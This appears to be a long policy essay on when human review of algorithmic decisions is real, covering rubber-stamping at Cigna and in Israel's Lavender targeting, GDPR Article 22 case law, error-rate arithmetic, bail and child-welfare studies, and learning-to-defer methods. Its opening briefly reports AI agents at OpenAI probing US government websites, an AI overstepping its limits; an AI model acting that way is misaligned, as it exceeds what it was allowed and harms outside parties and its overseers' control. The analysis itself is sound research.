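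The pause is good evidence that bad results can lower the level of automation even under strong competition. It is weaker evidence that readiness set the level originally, since OpenAI had given the agents those powers before it knew that its filter would work. Outside pressure may also have contributed to the pause. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, linked it to incidents that summer in which the company's agents had probed US government websites. A company might stop after such an embarrassment whatever it thought of the risk. OpenAI also did not give up on agents. Pistillo and colleagues report that in November its research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday.

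### Data that could settle the question

Counting cases won't show which explanation is more common. Inquiries and lawsuits document failures, and journals publish successful trials, but a benefits office that automated quietly with middling results leaves almost no public record.

A better dataset would follow many organisations over time and record each system's automation level and maturity separately. To measure the level, researchers would need to know what happens in practice at each stage of the decision chain, such as the share of suspensions that take effect before an official opens the file. To measure maturity, they would need error rates from live cases and the dates when managers learned of them. They would also need the caseload per official, the budget, competitors' actions, and any law that requires a human decision. Bosch and colleagues' scales for AI authority and for testing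 could be a starting point, but they rate the quality of an organisation's checks, not how often its system is wrong. An organisation that doesn't monitor its system after deployment, as may be true of some Pentagon projects in the GAO's survey, could not supply these error rates.

With such records, a researcher could estimate

*L*ₜ = *a* + *bR*ₜ₋₁ + *cP*ₜ₋₁ + *dG*ₜ + error

where *L* is the level of automation, *R* is the evidence of reliability in the previous period, *P* is the pressure in that period, *G* is the strength of any legal requirement for a human, and *a* is a starting level for each organisation. A large *b* would favour readiness and a large *c* would favour pressure. The estimate could still mislead, because pressure can cause an organisation to test its system, and some of the effect of pressure would then appear under *b*.

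The answer would be clearer if outside pressure changed suddenly while technical readiness stayed the same. Suppose 40 benefits offices use the same program with the same known error rate, and a hiring freeze hits 20 of them for reasons unrelated to the software. Before the freeze, 10% of suspensions in every office take effect without an official opening the file. A year later, the share is 40% in the offices with the freeze and 15% in the others. The program is equally reliable in both groups, so the staff shortage accounts for the extra 25 percentage points.

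## When does advice from a machine become the decision?

A benefits office can have an official approve every suspension and still leave the decisions to its software. The office is at level 5 on the ten-level scale. But if the official approves whatever the software recommends, claimants get the same outcomes as at level 8, where the software acts alone.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. The paper is about bosses and subordinates. A boss can always reverse a subordinate's choice, but if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things, the boss does better to accept the proposal than to choose without that knowledge. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

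In their model, the boss learns which option is best with probability *E*, and learning costs her *g*(*E*). If she learns it, she gets *B*. If she doesn't, she relies on the subordinate, who is informed with probability *e* and proposes his own favourite option, which is worth a fraction *α* of *B* to her on average. Her expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*)

She should keep investigating until the gain from learning a little more equals the extra cost:

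(1 − *αe*)*B* = *g*′(*E*)

Here the official is the boss and the software is the subordinate. The product *αe* is the share of a perfect decision's value that she gets by accepting the advice. Suppose *B* is 100 and investigating costs 50*E*², so that *g*′(*E*) = 100*E* and the best *E* is 1 − *αe*. If the advice gives her half the value of a perfect decision, she should investigate half the cases. At 90% she should investigate a tenth, and at 99% only one in a hundred. Better software therefore gains real authority while the official's job description stays the same.

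On this account, rubber-stamping can be a sensible use of the official's time, but only with respect to the harms she counts. If she gives a wrongly suspended claimant's lost rent half the weight it deserves, *B* halves and she investigates half as many cases as she should. Software has no goals of its own, so *α* depends on the people who designed it. If they set the threshold to save money, the advice may be poorly suited to what the official is supposed to achieve.

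### How officials lose the decision

Lack of time is probably the most common reason that a machine's advice becomes the decision. Aghion and Tirole conclude that an overloaded superior "involuntarily endorses many suboptimal projects", and that urgent decisions have a similar effect. An official with 300 flagged claims to review in a seven-hour day has 84 seconds for each. If a file takes four minutes to read, she can read at most 105 and has to approve the rest unread or leave them waiting.

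A default can have the same result even when she has time to read. Suppose approving a suspension takes one click, while refusing it requires a written explanation that takes 12 minutes. She could read three other files in that time. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that a suspension is wrong, she may well approve it anyway. An office can remove this bias by requiring a written explanation for approvals too, though it will process fewer claims.

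Managers can also set targets that penalize staff for disagreeing with an algorithm. In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, had told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days its algorithm predicted. The company said the tool was a guide and did not make coverage decisions. But a case manager who often departs from the guide under such a target puts her job at risk.

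More time won't help an official who lacks the necessary information. If her screen shows a fraud score of 0.7 but not the letter about the sister's loan, she won't find the mistake however long she looks. In *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, a conceptual essay on cheap machine evaluation, Hill (2026) similarly argues that if a summary omits an important qualification, no later check can restore it. He adds that a confidence threshold can change who decides in practice without changing the organisation chart, because it determines which cases reach a person.

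Automation bias can affect even someone with time, information and freedom to disagree. In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue that in most systems that make recommendations, the person starts from the machine's output instead of the case, works backwards to make sense of it, and may become a passive supervisor. Their paper is conceptual, so it can't show how large the effect is.

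Qazi, Ali and colleagues measured automation bias in a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. A randomly chosen half received advice without errors. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases.

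Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in gave doctors with sound advice an average score of 84.9%, and those with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points. If the three altered cases account for the whole unadjusted gap, the difference on those cases was about 23 points. No group worked without advice, so part of the gap may be help that the second group didn't get rather than harm from the planted errors. The doctors also worked from written cases, without seeing patients. Still, they had been trained to check the advice and were free to ignore it.

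### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system for checking claims at Cigna, a large American health insurer. The software compared each test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis and flagged combinations that Cigna did not accept. According to the report, Cigna's doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Internal documents showed that they refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 5,000 hours if they had spent one minute on each claim.

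Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting technology, not AI, and that it covered common, low-cost procedures. It also said that the checks took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. None of this contradicts the reporting on how briefly doctors reviewed claims. A patient whose claim is denied after treatment may also have to pay the bill.

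Cigna acknowledges that it used the system. The 1.2-second average comes from company documents that the reporters obtained, which is fairly strong evidence, although the average could include a few careful reviews among thousands of instant ones. It also doesn't show how many refusals were wrong. A refusal based on a billing code can be correct under the insurer's rules even if nobody opened the file, but then the software made the decision and the doctor only signed it.

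### Lavender and the 20-second check

An April 2024 investigation by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call drew on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza. The officers said that Lavender rated how likely people were to be militants and that, at its peak, it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. Early in the war, according to the investigation, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. They knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

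If that account is right, the check could catch an error only when Lavender had marked a woman, so any man marked by mistake would pass.

The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must independently check that attacking each target would be lawful and meet the army's own rules.

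Both sides therefore agree that the system existed and that people had formal authority over strikes, but they disagree about how those people used it. The 20-second and 10% figures come from the officers' testimony, not from published records. Similar accounts from six insiders are serious evidence, but they can't establish how typical the short checks were across the whole campaign. The army's reply mostly describes what its rules require, which is evidence of formal authority but provides little evidence about real authority.

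### When a credit score counts as a decision

European law has faced the same gap in lending. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A lender might expect to avoid this rule by having an employee make the final decision.

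The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's highest court (the CJEU) that lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

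The court applied three conditions. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. It based its view of the effects on the German court's finding that banks drew "strongly" on the score, so that a low one led to refusal "in almost all cases". Producing a score that plays such a "determining role" is itself an automated decision, even if a bank employee signs the refusal.

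The court's main reason was that a narrower reading would leave a gap. SCHUFA could avoid Article 22 by calling its score mere preparation. The bank did make a decision, but it usually couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, so the applicant would have nobody to ask about it.

The ruling doesn't ban credit scores. Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. According to the CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the German court still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

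It is unclear how much reliance counts as "strongly". As Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out, the court took its description of the banks' behaviour from the referring court, so it never had to set a threshold. The ruling probably covers a bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, but this is much less certain if the bank refuses only 60. The court also did not say whether the ruling covers a bank that investigates every applicant thoroughly and reaches the same result as the score in 98 of 100 cases.

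The judgment also concerns a score that one organisation passes to another. When a welfare office both runs the software and employs the official, the more natural question is whether she has a real part in the decision. Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and a token gesture is not enough.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a later case before the same court, concerned a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data, and that trade secrets did not automatically justify refusing one. The ruling addresses missing information but doesn't define "strongly".

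The rule may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the contract exception as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that automation could become lawful simply because a company's business model depends on it.

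EU governments were also sceptical. Their first draft position, from February 2026, would have deleted the proposal to let more decisions be fully automated, according to *Datenschutz-Reform*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed a negotiating position on 21 October. Negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament adopts its own position, according to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Until the EU adopts a change, the existing Article 22 applies.

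### Measuring whether review is real

The obvious measure of a reviewer's influence is how often she overrides the machine. If *ε* is the machine's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *w* the wrongful override rate, then

override rate = *εc* + (1 − *ε*)*w*

Very different offices can have the same override rate, as these invented figures for 1,000 claims show.

| Office | Machine errors | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Override rate | Errors left standing |
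|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate software, careful official | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| Faulty software, official who seldom reads | 200 | 10 | 0 | 1% | 190 |
| Faulty software, official who overrides at random | 200 | 2 | 8 | 1% | 198 |

An auditor can tell these offices apart by planting errors. She puts, say, 100 suspensions she knows are wrong into the officials' normal queue and blocks them from taking effect. The first office should catch nearly all of them, the second about five and the third about one. Airport security uses the same method, with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command also used it.

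Planted errors also help estimate how often the machine is wrong. If officials rarely overturn correct outputs, the error rate is roughly the override rate divided by the catch rate. In the second office, that is 1% divided by 5%, or 20%.

If the planted errors are more obvious than the software's real mistakes, the estimated catch rate will be too high. Planting many of them can also make officials more alert than usual, since people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. An auditor should therefore copy mistakes the system has made and spread them thinly over several months.

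Time per case is easier to collect because the software can log it. It works best for ruling out real review. If a file takes four minutes to read and an official approves it in six seconds, she hasn't read it. Taking four minutes is much weaker evidence that she did, since she may have been doing something else. The full spread of times is more useful than the average, especially alongside a record of whether she opened the supporting documents. An official who spends six seconds on simple and complicated claims alike is probably not reading either.

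Blind second decisions take the most work. The office draws a random sample of claims and gives each to a second official, who sees the original file but not the software's recommendation or the first official's decision. Suppose the first officials overrode the software in five of 500 claims, while the second officials disagreed with it in 75. Some of that difference is ordinary human variation, so a third official should also decide the same claims blind. If the second and third officials disagree in only 30 claims, that variation probably doesn't explain the gap, and the first officials were most likely following the software's recommendations.

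The comparison doesn't show who was right in the 75 disputed claims. Finding out requires further investigation. Whether overrides make decisions more accurate overall is a separate question.

In a cheaper version, the official records her own judgement before seeing the software's recommendation. This gives the office a blind decision in every case and may reduce automation bias. But Holmberg and colleagues warn that she may become anchored to her first answer, and she still has to make sense of the software's output.

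Blind review also can't reveal an error in the file itself, such as the averaged wages in Michigan's fraud cases. For part of the sample, the second official should therefore start by phoning the claimant or asking the employer for payslips.

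## Does a human with the final say make decisions better?

Organisations that give a person the final say usually expect her to correct the machine's mistakes. She will correct some of them, but she will also overturn some outputs that were right. If she adds more mistakes than she corrects, the decisions get worse.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an official in a benefits office reviews every output of the office's software. Let *e* be the software's error rate, *c* her catch rate (the share of its errors that she corrects) and *f* her wrongful override rate (the share of its correct outputs that she overturns). A claim ends in error if the software is wrong and she misses it, or if the software is right and she overturns it:

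errors after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review removes *ec* errors per claim and adds (1 − *e*)*f*, so it helps only when the first figure is larger. Rearranged, that means

*e* > *f*/(*c* + *f*)

If a reviewer catches 70% of the software's errors and overturns 1% of its correct outputs, the software's break-even error rate is 0.01/0.71, or about 1.4%. The table shows the effect of her review on 10,000 claims when the software's error rate is above or below that level.

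| | Immature software (*e* = 2%) | Mature software (*e* = 0.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 200 | 50 |
| Errors she corrects | 140 | 35 |
| Errors she misses | 60 | 15 |
| Correct outputs she overturns | 98 | About 100 |
| Errors after review | 158 | About 115 |

She cuts the immature software's error rate from 2% to about 1.6% but raises the mature software's from 0.5% to about 1.1%. She is equally careful with both, but the mature software makes fewer mistakes for her to catch, while she still has just as many correct outputs that she might wrongly change.

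In other words, review reduces errors when more than half of the overrides are right. With the immature software, 140 of her 238 overrides are right (59%), compared with 35 of about 135 (26%) with the mature software.

The more accurate the software is, the fewer correct outputs the reviewer can overturn before her review adds more errors than it removes. If the software were wrong in one claim per 1,000 and she still caught 70% of its errors, the limit would be about seven in every 10,000 correct outputs.

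In practice, *c* and *f* probably change when the software does. Better software makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be harder to spot, so the official may catch a smaller share of them. She may also overturn fewer correct outputs if she has learned to trust the software. An office that measured *c* and *f* on last year's version should measure them again on the current one.

### When some errors cost more

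The formula so far treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose the official reviews only proposed suspensions. Letting a wrong one through does harm *H* to an honest claimant, and blocking a right one costs the office *L*. Review then does more good than harm when

*e* > *fL*/(*cH* + *fL*)

If *H* is four times *L*, the break-even error rate falls from 1.4% to about 0.36%, and even the mature software becomes worth reviewing. If *H* is £1,000 and *L* is £250, the 50 errors in 10,000 suspensions cost £50,000 without review. With review, the 15 missed errors cost £15,000 and the roughly 100 wrongful overrides cost about £25,000. The reviewer more than doubles the number of errors but cuts the total harm by a fifth, to about £40,000.

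The saving is only about £10,000, or £1 per suspension, which pays for three minutes of her time if she costs £20 an hour. For the immature software, the saving is about £11.55 per suspension, which pays for more than half an hour.

Review can also be harder to justify when wrongly rejecting a recommendation does more harm than wrongly accepting one. For example, software on a child-protection hotline might recommend which calls to investigate. If a worker wrongly rejects a recommendation, a child may stay in danger, and if she wrongly accepts one, a family has a needless visit. If the first mistake is ten times as bad, a reviewer with the same catch and override rates does net good only when more than 12.5% of the recommendations are wrong. An agency may therefore want people to review only one kind of output. Medicare's WISeR pilot similarly requires a clinician to review refusals but not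 approvals.

### What experiments have found

The largest summary of the evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. The researchers registered their method in advance and screened 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. They kept 74 that reported how well people alone, the AI alone, and the two together performed. These papers contained 106 experiments and 370 measured effects.

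To compare experiments that scored performance in different ways, they used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. In most comparisons, the baseline was the human alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

| Human and AI together, compared with | Hedges' *g* |
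|---|---|
| The better of the two alone, all tasks | −0.23 |
| The better of the two alone, tasks of deciding between options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two alone, tasks of creating content | +0.19 |
| The better of the two alone, where the human was better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two alone, where the AI was better | −0.54 |
| The human alone, all tasks | +0.64 |

The AI usually helped people, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. The gain in creative tasks rests on 34 effects and could be zero, although it differs reliably from the loss in decision tasks. If the law requires a person to decide, the relevant comparison is with the human alone. The figure for that comparison, +0.64, may be too high because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that experiments in which AI helped people were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the comparison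 with the better of the two.

People made the final choice in over 95% of the systems, so the results are directly relevant to human review. A human and an AI together tended to do better than either alone when the human was the better decider, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong. Its two tasks drew people from the same pool and used the same screen layout, each with an AI that was right 73% of the time. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the pair 69%. On classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the pair 90%.

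With the hotel reviews, errors rose from 27 to 31 per 100, which under the review formula means that people introduced four more errors per 100 than they corrected. With the birds, errors fell from 27 to ten per 100, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors, a catch rate of at least 63%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

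*Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an In-Mind article on the psychology of such decisions, gives three reasons why people overturn a machine that is usually right. People responsible for a decision feel a need to contribute to it, they act as if the AI were less accurate than they have been told, and they trust human judgement more than a machine's. All three would raise *f*, whereas automation bias lowers *c*. The same reviewer can show both tendencies, following the machine when a file looks routine and overruling it when something stands out.

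### How far the experiments apply today

The average of −0.23 is a poor guide to any particular workplace, because the results varied enormously. Among the 315 effects from decision tasks scored by accuracy, the human and AI together beat whichever did better alone in 140 (44%). In addition, many participants were crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for pay and have much less at stake than a judge or a benefits official.

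AI systems have also changed since the search for studies ended in June 2023, three months after the release of GPT-4. For 65 of the 370 effects, the researchers made up the AI's output instead of using a real system. Losses were large with simple statistical models (−0.59) and close to zero with deep learning (−0.02). The average also rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to +0.11 for those published in 2023, though neither of the last two years' averages differed reliably from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues think researchers may simply have got better at designing experiments in which people and AI help each other.

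It is unclear whether current systems would make human involvement more or less helpful. If AI outperforms people at more tasks, more decisions fall into the group where human involvement made performance worse. But a reviewer can now ask a model what evidence it used and what would change its answer. The replies might help her find its mistakes, or might lead her to drop a justified objection. The experiments also measured average performance, and Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in fields such as bail and radiology, it may be worth keeping a person who slightly lowers the average if she prevents a few very serious errors.

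### Whether reviewers had a chance to learn

A simpler explanation for people's poor performance in these experiments may be that they were rarely told when they were wrong. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) checked whether participants in the same 74 studies were told the correct answer after each case. Only ten studies gave this feedback in any condition. The typical study had one session, no practice and a median of 30 trials, so participants had little chance to learn where the AI was weak.

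With feedback, the human-AI pair did slightly better than the better partner alone (*g* = 0.12), and without feedback it did slightly worse (−0.17). Neither figure differs reliably from zero, and the evidence that they differ from each other is weak. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its outputs, with the pair doing better than the better partner by 0.30 with feedback and worse by 0.31 without it. A plausible reading is that explanations make advice more convincing whether or not it is right, and only people who see the results can learn which explanations to believe.

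Berger and colleagues rightly call their evidence tentative. The gain with explanations and feedback comes from only 24 effects. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having tasks that are easier to learn. The pattern still held when the researchers allowed for the other features that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded.

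If feedback matters, many real reviewers resemble the participants who got none. A benefits official learns that she wrongly approved a suspension only if the claimant complains or appeals, and she may never learn that she wrongly blocked one. An office could correct this by investigating a random sample of her decisions and telling her the results, but it would have to pay for the investigations.

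### Judges who overrule a bail score

Field studies avoid some of these problems because the reviewers are professionals making real decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges between 2016 and 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm there scores people who have been arrested and recommends whether to release them while their case is pending, but the judge can override it. The judges did so in 18% of cases, detaining 12% of the people it recommended releasing and releasing 54% of those it recommended detaining.

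By law, the judges were to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested for a new offence, so it is easier than usual to tell who decided well. But nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done. To estimate this, Angelova and colleagues used the court's rota, which assigned defendants to judges almost at random within a given shift. Some judges released nearly everyone whose score was below a certain level, so the misconduct rate they saw was close to the true rate for that group. The researchers extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate for everyone below each score.

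They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a judge who is simply more lenient than the algorithm would otherwise look less accurate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if she had released the 80% with the lowest scores.

The researchers estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. Of the people the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again. The researchers estimated that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone, which suggests that the people they detained were less risky, on average, than the people they released.

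These figures depend on the extrapolation. If the researchers had not used the random assignment and had assumed nothing about the detained defendants, they could only have said that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm. A more cautious version of their method still gives a share of at least 87%, and the result is similar for missed court dates, new crimes and violent crimes separately. The claim about random release is less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

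A trial in Wisconsin had a different result. For *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) showed a Dane County judge a risk score in about half of bail hearings, chosen at random. The judge's decisions differed from the score's recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge hadn't seen the score and 25% when the judge had. Seeing the score did not make the decisions more accurate, but following it alone would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who would have caused no trouble without it. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

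The two studies may conflict less than they appear to. In the Wisconsin hearings where the judge did not see the score, the score recommended cash bail in 36% of cases and the judge imposed it in 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted needless bail as an error, so a score with a harsh cut-off would do badly in their comparison even if it ranked defendants well. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in strictness by holding the release rate fixed. The Wisconsin judge may have been better than the score at deciding how strict to be overall, even though most of the mid-Atlantic judges were worse than the algorithm at choosing which defendants to release.

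In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research on courts and concluded that risk scores have so far had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing decisions.

### Call workers who corrected a faulty score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff probably protected some children by overriding a risk-scoring tool. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that uses public records to score the risk in each case from 1 to 20. Cases with the highest predicted risk of a child being removed from home are labeled "mandatory", and workers need a supervisor's approval to skip investigating them.

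A technical fault then caused the tool to read some records as zero, so it displayed wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and checked what the workers had done. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the workers investigated almost 60% of those where the true score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. The displayed scores covered the same range in both groups, so the workers must have recognized the danger from other information.

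The investigations suggest the call workers were right to worry. The county opened a case for the family in more than half of the investigations in that range where the score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. If workers had just followed the displayed score, they would have missed many of these families. But the study can't show what would have happened to the children, and the staff who opened the cases may have relied on the same records as the call workers.

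The workers were less good at noticing scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases with a "mandatory" label, and 57% of those where the label was a mistake. So they rejected the label somewhat more often when it was wrong, but still followed it in most of those cases. The need for a supervisor's approval may have discouraged them from overriding it, or they may have preferred making a needless visit to missing a child in danger, which would be reasonable if missing a child is the much worse mistake.

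The tool was useful to them despite its faults. After they began using it, they still investigated about 45% of calls, but the share of investigated calls that led the county to open a new case rose from 18% to 21%. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could have contributed to the rise.

### What good reviewers do differently

The hotline workers had information that the score lacked, because they had heard the call and could look up the records that the tool was misreading. In Michigan, by contrast, staff who checked fraud accusations often worked from the same averaged wages as the computer and repeated its mistakes. The mid-Atlantic judges were in between. They usually decided before speaking to the defendant, using a report that contained everything the algorithm used plus a few extra facts, such as an officer's note that the person was mentally ill or had threatened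 a witness.

Some judges made good use of those extra facts. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 10% of the judges beat the algorithm. The judges they classed as skilled overrode it about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar records. To find out what the skilled judges were adding, the researchers built models that predicted judges' decisions from only the facts the algorithm had. The skilled judges did better than the models of their decisions, so other information was probably helping them. The less skilled judges did worse than the models of theirs, which suggests that the extra information mostly made their decisions more erratic.

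The less skilled judges put too much weight on an address in another state, which predicts little, and too little on the officers' warnings. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no visible benefit. In a survey, they ranked demographic factors such as race higher than the skilled judges did. The skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

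Years on the bench made no clear difference to skill. Poor feedback could explain this, since a judge never learns whether someone she detained would have come back to court. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the skilled group, and no other background factor stood out. That difference could be chance, because the study tested several characteristics on only 62 judges.

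Training may matter more than seniority. Allegheny's workers had learned to assess calls before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterwards would do as well. If they wouldn't, an office could have good reviewers for several years and then gradually lose them as they retire. The office might prevent this by having new staff decide some cases without seeing the tool's score.

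Letting only skilled reviewers override the machine could be hard in practice, because it is difficult to measure how skilled each reviewer is. Skill seems to last, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half. But Angelova and colleagues found that, even with hundreds of cases per judge, most of their estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to show reliably how well each had done.

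A benefits office would have the same trouble. The official in the first example, working with the immature software, is right in 59% of her overrides. If the office investigated 100 of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 49% to 69%, so it couldn't be sure that she was doing more good than harm. She overrides about 2.4% of claims, so she would have to review some 4,200 to make 100 overrides, which would take nearly ten months at 100 claims a week.

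## How should cases be divided between people and machines?

An official who reviews every output of the benefits software spends most of her time on claims it got right. The office might get better decisions from the same staff by sending her only the claims where she is likely to help, or by using her judgement differently.

### Passing doubtful cases to a person

Under *deferral*, the machine decides the cases it rates as safe and passes the rest to a person. The office has to choose how doubtful a claim must be before the software passes it on. Suppose a wrong decision costs £1,000, an official gets 5% of the passed claims wrong, and each review costs £20. Passing a claim then costs £70 on average, made up of £20 for her time and £50 for her expected errors. Letting the software decide costs £1,000 times its chance of error, so the office should pass the claim when that chance is above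 7%. In general, it should pass a claim when

*p* > *h* + *r*/*C*

where *p* is the machine's chance of error, *h* is the human's, *r* is the cost of review and *C* is the cost of a wrong decision. The cost of review includes any delay. If passed claims wait three weeks and each week does £20 of harm, *r* rises to £80 and the threshold to 13%.

The table applies the 7% rule to 10,000 invented claims.

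| Software's chance of error | Claims | Errors if the software decides | Errors if officials decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,000 | 80 | 400 |
| 10% | 1,500 | 150 | 75 |
| 30% | 500 | 150 | 25 |

If the software decides everything, it makes 380 errors, which cost £380,000. If officials decide everything, their 500 errors and their time cost £700,000. With deferral, the software decides the 8,000 safest claims and officials decide the other 2,000. Together they make 180 errors, at a total cost of £220,000 including review.

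The rule fails when the software is confident but wrong. Suppose 300 of the claims rated at 1% involve loans between relatives, and the software actually gets 40% of those wrong. It never passes them to an official, so about 120 claimants get a wrong decision that nobody checks. Changing the threshold won't help much, because the software gives these claims the same rating as the others. The office can find the problem only by investigating a random sample of the claims the software decided. In a sample of 400, it would expect four errors if the ratings were right, but about ten if the loan claims were misrated in this way.

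The rule also fails if the passed claims are harder for people too. Missing papers and contradictory records can make a claim as hard for an official as for a program. If officials get 15% of the 2,000 passed claims wrong instead of 5%, the total cost rises to £420,000, and letting the software decide every claim would have cost less. With *h* at 15%, the correct threshold is 17%, and the office should pass only the 500 most doubtful claims, for a total cost of £315,000. The office therefore has to measure its officials' error rate on the claims they would receive, which may be much higher than their rate on ordinary ones.

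### Learning to defer

The 7% rule assumes that every passed claim costs the same £70, although officials are better at some claims than others. Early research on programs that can abstain from a decision also used a constant cost, according to *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023). In 2018 Madras, Pitassi and Zemel replaced that constant with the human expert's decisions, in the first framework for *learning to defer*. Developers train the program together with its rule for passing cases, using past cases for which they have both the correct answer and the human's.

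The aim is to minimise the number of cases in which whoever decides is wrong. A computer can't easily do this directly, because a small adjustment to a program usually leaves the count unchanged and gives no hint of which way to adjust next. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a smooth substitute that has the same best solution. The program divides a total of 1 among the possible answers and one extra option, "pass". For each training case, the developers calculate

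loss = −log(share for the correct answer) − *m* × log(share for "pass")

where *m* is 1 if the human was right and 0 if she was wrong. A program with a low loss gives a large share to the correct answer, and a large share to "pass" where people tend to be right.

If a type of claim is fraudulent 70% of the time and officials judge it correctly 90% of the time, the average loss is lowest when the software's shares for "fraud", "honest" and "pass" are in the ratio 0.7 : 0.3 : 0.9, or about 37%, 16% and 47%. "Pass" has the largest share, so an official gets the claim. If officials were right only 60% of the time, the shares would be about 44%, 19% and 38%, and the software would decide. The software passes a claim when the official is more likely to be right than its own best answer, so it keeps a claim it is uncertain about if officials would judge it even less accurately. This calculation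 leaves out the cost of officials' time, which an office would have to add.

An official can sometimes decide better than even the best possible program because she has information that the program lacks. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) states this assumption, and in the benefits office the assumption would hold whenever she phones the claimant.

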